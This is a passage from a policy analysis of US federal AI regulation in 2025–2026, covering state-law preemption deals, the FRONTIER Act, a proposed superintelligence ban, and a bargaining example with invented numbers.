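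Some Democrats, including Lori Trahan in the FRONTIER Act and Amy Klobuchar in the Senate talks, have already been willing to give that support in return for concessions. House Democrats no longer have to worry about giving Republicans a victory before the election, and a bill in 2027 would be at least partly their own achievement. Smith and two coauthors expect the election to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but think it could lead to a federal standard.

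President Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate unless the new majority changes the rules. Trump would probably want preemption in return for signing binding rules on developers, and Democrats can refuse to pass preemption without such rules. If they can't agree, state laws will remain in force except where courts block them.

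The new majority's committee chairs don't need Trump's signature to call company executives and officials to testify, or to demand documents about how the government tests new models. The Democratic senators who complained about that testing in August could do little more than write a letter. Investigations would not bind AI developers, but they could make public the kind of evidence that companies now share privately with officials.

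### The proposal to ban superintelligence

Some members of Congress want to go much further than audits. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Superintelligence usually means AI that is far more capable than people at almost everything. According to the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw such systems and any system with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

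Reason objected mainly that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. The precursor clause allows this objection. A law that banned only finished superintelligence might apply too late to be useful, so drafters have to name warning signs that appear earlier. The earlier those signs appear, the more likely current models already show some of them.

In November, Casar said that a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement, should be a priority for the next Congress. Lawmakers would not have to define superintelligence, but they would still have to decide how much AI could be used to build better AI. Developers already use it for this, so a ban on all such use would stop current work, while a ban on fully automated research might not affect anyone yet.

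Neither ban is likely to become law while Trump is president, since he promised in September never to "stifle" AI. But the bans could still affect negotiations over milder rules. An AI company that rejected the FRONTIER Act in 2026 was comparing it with the existing state laws. In 2027 it will also have to consider what a Democratic Congress might pass under a different president after January 2029.

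## Who gains when a federal law is delayed?

Hashim's last claim is that opponents of regulation face worse terms than they could have had a year earlier. Checking this requires an earlier deal to compare with. Several people proposed trading preemption for federal safety rules in 2025, but Hashim argued against the best known of these proposals.

### The trades proposed in 2025

The proposal closest to Hashim's date came from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. In his June 2025 newspaper article, Amodei called the moratorium too blunt and asked the White House and Congress to work on a transparency standard for AI companies instead, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* (2025). That would have been a mild law, but it was only a request, and the moratorium senators were then debating came with no federal rules.

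Ted Cruz tried again in September, after the Senate had struck out his moratorium. Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) describes a "light-touch" plan with five pillars, one of which was to prevent burdensome state AI rules. Other pillars included free speech and stopping "nefarious uses" of AI. R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act* points out that the framework was not a formal bill. The accompanying bill would have let companies ask for two-year waivers from certain federal regulations. Cruz was proposing fewer state and federal rules, so safety advocates who wanted duties on frontier developers had no offer to accept.

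Dean Ball made a more serious offer a few weeks later. Ball had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration and wanted preemption, but had come to doubt its political prospects. His draft bill, published in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, would impose two duties. Companies that spent heavily on AI research would have to publish how they test for and reduce the risks of their most advanced models. Companies with very popular chatbots would have to publish a document describing how they intend their models to behave, with an annex on any changes they make for children. Only the first duty would apply to a company such as Safe Superintelligence, which spends heavily but plans to release nothing until it has built superintelligence, and only the second to Character.AI, whose companion chatbots are popular but probably cheaper to develop.

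In return, states could not pass laws aimed at AI developers on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health for three years. The ban would then lapse, but the federal duties would continue. People could still sue under ordinary state law throughout. Ball acknowledged that the duties would require little of the companies, most of which already wrote such safety documents. He called them "as modest a cost to bear" for three years of preemption "as one could possibly hope".

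In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, the policy writer Anton Leicht supported the trade but thought Ball's bill offered safety advocates too little. The bill would mostly have copied California's SB 53 into federal law, and safety advocates did not think SB 53 was in enough danger to justify breaking with their allies to protect it. Leicht thought they would need at least something like light testing of models before release.

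Leicht wanted both sides to hurry because voters were starting to care about AI's effects on jobs and children. That would hurt people who wanted no rules, but it would not necessarily help people worried about engineered pandemics, because a union or a parents' group has no particular reason to fight for a clause on biological testing. Leicht also feared that Leading the Future could scare congressional offices away from safety groups just by mentioning its $100 million.

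Two other proposals from that autumn were far apart. Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) describes a bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, that would make developers submit their most advanced models for testing before deployment. Their bill went beyond disclosure months before Illinois acted. BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, cites a source who said that in November negotiators on the defence bill were discussing a narrower preemption that might have left children's safety and transparency to the states. SB 53 might have survived that version, though Illinois might not have been able to add audits.

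### Hashim's answer in October 2025

In Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, Hashim called Ball and Leicht's trade "a terrible idea" and thought it could not pass. Supporters of the moratorium had failed to find even 50 votes in the Senate, and a new attempt would probably need 60. Democrats would demand exceptions for subjects such as child safety, and each exception would probably lose some Republican votes. Hashim also warned that advocates who abandoned their allies to get a deal would struggle to find allies again. He thought the super PAC threat was overstated, and the results of the 2026 elections largely supported that view.

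If the "best deal" of May 2026 was Ball's, then Hashim was blaming opponents for missing a trade that he had told advocates to refuse. The two positions are consistent, since the trade could have been good for opponents and bad for advocates. But if advocates had followed his advice, opponents couldn't have made the deal.

Hashim did name a trade he would accept. Congress would pass a transparency law, formally authorise CAISI and perhaps set up a testing regime, in exchange for overriding state laws on only those subjects. His later claim is best compared with this proposal. Nine months afterwards, the FRONTIER Act offered opponents a similarly narrow preemption in return for annual audits, adequacy assessments and a federal power to halt a model. If enough Democrats would have voted for Hashim's terms in October 2025, narrow preemption required much larger concessions by July.

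Nobody knows whether opponents would have accepted Hashim's terms. He was a journalist describing what he would settle for, and no sponsor put those terms in a bill. Opponents also had little reason to want them. In October 2025 California had the only frontier law in the country, so preempting only such laws would have freed opponents from one light statute and any that New York passed next. They wanted relief from laws like Colorado's, which Hashim's terms would have left in place.

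In *AI #143*, from November 2025, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who often writes about AI risk, also said he could see a case for a moratorium of two or three years if it came with strong federal transparency rules. But he thought the companies' real offer was "nothing, or damn close to nothing". According to Leicht's *The Night Before Preemption*, Leading the Future was then spending $10 million on a three-week push for preemption and had proposed no text for a federal framework. The White House's framework of March 2026 did not improve much on this. A LessWrong post, *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, welcomed the White House's acceptance that Congress has to pass a law, but complained that the framework would replace the most important state laws with "essentially nothing".

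A few people on the safety side described mild terms they could accept, but nobody with the power to offer those terms did so. Leicht suggested that even a good offer might have failed, because opponents of preemption were happy to wait for a friendlier Congress and might have taken it as a sign that a better offer would come in a year.

### A bargaining example with invented numbers

Suppose both sides score AI rules by strictness, from 0 for no rules to 100 for very strict ones. For each point of strictness, the advocates gain one point and the opponents lose one. State laws that require published safety plans score 30. The advocates lose 10 points if they wait another year for a federal law, because an accident might happen first. The opponents lose 10 points if they have to follow several sets of state rules instead of one.

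Without a deal, the advocates have 30 points minus 10, so they would accept any federal law that scores at least 20. The opponents bear 30 plus 10, so they would accept any law that scores up to 40. A federal disclosure law that scores 30 and overrides the states would suit both. The table shows what happens when one of the numbers changes.

| Invented situation | State laws | Advocates' cost of waiting | Opponents' cost of separate rulebooks | Weakest law advocates accept | Strictest law opponents accept |
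|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States require published plans | 30 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Illinois adds audits | 45 | 10 | 10 | 35 | 55 |
| Illinois adds audits, and waiting looks more dangerous | 45 | 25 | 10 | 20 | 55 |
| Illinois adds audits, and states' rules diverge | 45 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 65 |

Once Illinois adds audits, the disclosure law at 30 is below the advocates' minimum of 35. Hashim makes this argument about Obernolte's offer. But the opponents' limit also rises, from 40 to 55, because their fallback has become worse. A stronger state law therefore makes any deal stricter, but not necessarily less likely.

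If advocates come to think that a year's delay is much more dangerous, however, their minimum drops back to 20 and they accept the weak disclosure law again, even though Illinois has audits.

An event that makes waiting look dangerous can also make weak rules look useless. In 2025 Amodei asked only for transparency, which he later described as all that had felt possible. In June 2026, after Mythos, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for compulsory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It also proposed letting the government block a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. He attributed his larger demands to what the models could do, and state laws had little to do with them.

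The opponents' wish for one rulebook explains the last row. If states write different rules that are no stricter overall, the opponents will accept a federal law of up to 65 to escape them. If the states copy each other, as OpenAI hoped, separate rulebooks add almost no burden and the limit falls towards 45. The limit would also be near 45 for an investor who dislikes all rules and doesn't much mind how many versions there are.

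The table leaves out the possibility that Congress would override the states and ask for nothing in return, which mattered a great deal in 2025. If both sides in the first row give this an even chance, the opponents expect to bear 20 points without a deal, half of 40, so they would refuse the disclosure law at 30. The advocates expect to keep 15 points from the states, less 10 for waiting, so they would accept a law that scores only 5. A deal is still possible, but only between 5 and 20.

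On these numbers, opponents could have won preemption with the fewest concessions in the early summer of 2025, while the moratorium still seemed likely to pass. Their threat weakened when the Senate struck out the moratorium, and again when Congress left preemption out of the defence bill. This is a better argument for Hashim's "best deal" than the one he made, although it has nothing to do with Illinois. It also suggests that opponents offered so little at the time because they thought they might get preemption without conceding anything. Leicht interpreted the leaked draft of Trump's December order as an attempt to restore the threat by making people who relied on state laws less sure of keeping them.

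### The case for delay as a success

An opponent of regulation could reply to Hashim that the delay had so far given developers another year without binding federal rules. The state laws that filled the gap were light, as Hashim admitted of SB 315. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) gives the example of Elon Musk's xAI, which complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a cursory safety framework that describes its practices in general terms. The Illinois audits do not start until 2028.

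AI companies can also grow a great deal in a year. According to Transformer, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from nearly $7 billion in October 2025 to more than $47 billion by late May 2026. A company growing that fast might prefer strict rules in 2028 to mild ones in 2026.

Opponents could also say that they could still act later, because Congress can override a state law years after it passes. Mowshowitz had made a related point when arguing against preemption, saying that if state rules ever became a real obstacle, Congress could identify the ones responsible and override those. An opponent can accept that reasoning and conclude that nothing the states did in 2026 was permanent.

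Supporters of preemption might not need to offer concessions to safety advocates. According to Loesel (2026), a policy analyst, Trump administration officials held meetings in June 2026 about a package that would trade children's online safety and digital likeness rules for preemption. Loesel wanted the White House to refuse because he thought the rules would restrict free speech. Such a package could attract senators who cared about children and musicians and had no strong view on frontier models. Scott Wisor's prediction that advocates would not accept "a weak deal" would then matter much less, because Congress would be making the deal with someone else. Leicht had warned safety advocates about this outcome.

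The weakest part of this case is the value it puts on the year of delay. The mildest federal rules proposed in 2025 would have required documents that most frontier developers already wrote and that California has required under SB 53 since January 2026. Anthropic's revenue still grew while SB 53 was in force. Avoiding a federal version of the law therefore saved the companies very little. The delay was worth more if the alternative was the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, but Congress was not close to passing that.

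Delay also did not stop the federal government from intervening. On 12 June 2026 the administration used its export powers to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its new model, Fable 5. Bullock reports that this in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public altogether. The Commerce Department had no law written for the purpose, and Anthropic got no hearing. Opponents of regulation had spent a year warning that federal rules would become a licensing system, and the government had now improvised one without any such rules. A statute with a fixed procedure could have protected developers from this as well as restrained them. Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, by a writer who wants Congress to set the rules, argued that such actions had made more room than ever for a deal, though the two sides could not agree on what deal was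 on offer.

Being able to preempt state laws later is also less useful if the votes for it disappear. The industry began lobbying Congress harder the day after Trump signed his order in June, but AI companies were "likely too late", according to *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* (2026), a news extract posted by Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office. After the November elections, opponents of the state laws can still ask Congress to preempt them, but they will have to ask Democrats, who are likely to want more in return than Hashim did in October 2025.

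### Should advocates accept preemption?

Safety advocates debated whether to delay a federal law after Obernolte and Trahan published their June draft. Leicht thought the draft was a worthwhile trade because it would start building the federal capacity needed to govern AI. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, also wanted Congress to pass it, but only with narrower preemption.

Bullock argues that AI may need serious regulation within ten years, and perhaps within two. Only the federal government has the staff and legal authority for that job, and it cannot build them up in a few months after an emergency. A law that gives an agency modest duties now would let it hire people and learn.

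His second argument concerns audits. Illinois has no explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Because developers choose and pay their auditors, Bullock expects auditors to compete by being easy on their clients. He thinks the state government "on its best day" has a small fraction of the federal government's capacity to stop them. A federal agency could set minimum standards for audits and revoke the licence of a firm that approved everything. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner op-ed from Fathom, supported the draft for similar reasons, though Fathom promotes IVOs and was also defending its own idea.

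Critics doubted that the federal government would use these powers. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, said that without federal workers to enforce it the law would be "just words on paper", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In 2025 Mowshowitz had raised the worse possibility that an administration might enforce the rules selectively to pressure companies it disliked. Bullock conceded that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had shown little interest in AI safety, but replied that it is still useful to have the powers in law before there is the political will to use them. The Fable order strengthens his reply, because it shows that an administration can act arbitrarily against a developer without any AI statute.

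The advocates disagreed more about preemption than about the federal rules. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI favoured the June draft's IVOs but said that "the states should continue to lead on AI protections". Congress could allow both by making the federal audits a minimum that states could add to, but opponents of regulation would have no reason to vote for that. The trade group NetChoice attacked the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" even though the draft included preemption.

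Bullock worried that Congress would freeze the rules of 2026. States had passed frontier laws far more easily than Congress had, and they would probably pass stricter ones between 2027 and 2029 in response to more capable models. Hashim made the same point in Transformer in June, writing that after preemption, every later attempt to strengthen the rules would have to be made at the federal level, where advocates had won nothing so far.

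Bullock thought a compromise was possible. He expected nearly all safety groups to support the bill or stay neutral if it clearly overrode only state rules on transparency, incident reports and audits, and replaced each with a stronger federal rule. The FRONTIER Act, which preempts state law on roughly those three subjects, tested that prediction within weeks, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) still objected. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Brad Carson credited the sponsors with fixing some problems but said the preemption clause might accidentally override consumer and patient safety laws. He also objected that preemption would now be permanent.

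Permanent preemption is a loss for advocates. They would need a new majority in Congress to strengthen the law, whereas the June draft's end date would have forced supporters of preemption to bargain again. The loss would be smaller if courts let states ban dangerous releases or order shutdowns, as the bill's wording may allow.

Carson's other main complaint was that preemption would begin at once, while the market of private assessors would take years to set up. This is a strong objection to the adequacy assessments, but no state requires those, so advocates would not lose an existing protection while they waited. The compliance audits would not have to wait for licences. If Congress had passed the bill in October 2026, they would have started a year later, before the first audit in Illinois. Early preemption would most threaten the disclosures and incident reports that California already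 requires. Congress could protect these by starting each part of the preemption only when the matching federal duty begins.

ARI also objected to leaving developers to weigh the benefits and dangers of a risky model before releasing it. The state frontier laws also leave that decision to developers, but the FRONTIER Act would at least let the government step in after release. The objection is a good reason to ask for a stronger bill, but a weak reason to prefer the current laws in Illinois, California and New York.

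Many of the advocates' allies opposed any such trade. The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and a flight attendants' union gave the June draft a "hard no". Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, organised a letter against it, whose signers included the service workers' union SEIU, Common Cause and the Center for Biological Diversity. These groups were defending state laws on children, civil rights and work, and most gain little from an audit of a biological-weapons test. Hashim had warned in October about losing such allies. The FRONTIER Act's narrower preemption reduces that risk.

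By June, Hashim was less sure that waiting was wise. He wrote that hoping for a better bill from a Democratic Congress would mean losing time, which could be "a very expensive price to pay". In the bargaining example's terms, the advocates who wanted to pass an improved bill thought waiting would do a lot of harm, while ARI gave more weight to what states might do next.

Because of the split, the advocates also have no single minimum. A federal bill needs enough Democratic votes, not ARI's approval, and the Democrat Lori Trahan had agreed to broad preemption in June while ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI opposed it. If other Democrats are as willing as Trahan, opponents of regulation could get preemption by conceding less than the strictest advocates demand. But they could also be blocked from their own side, because some conservatives will not vote for preemption on any terms. Chip Roy,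 a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter".
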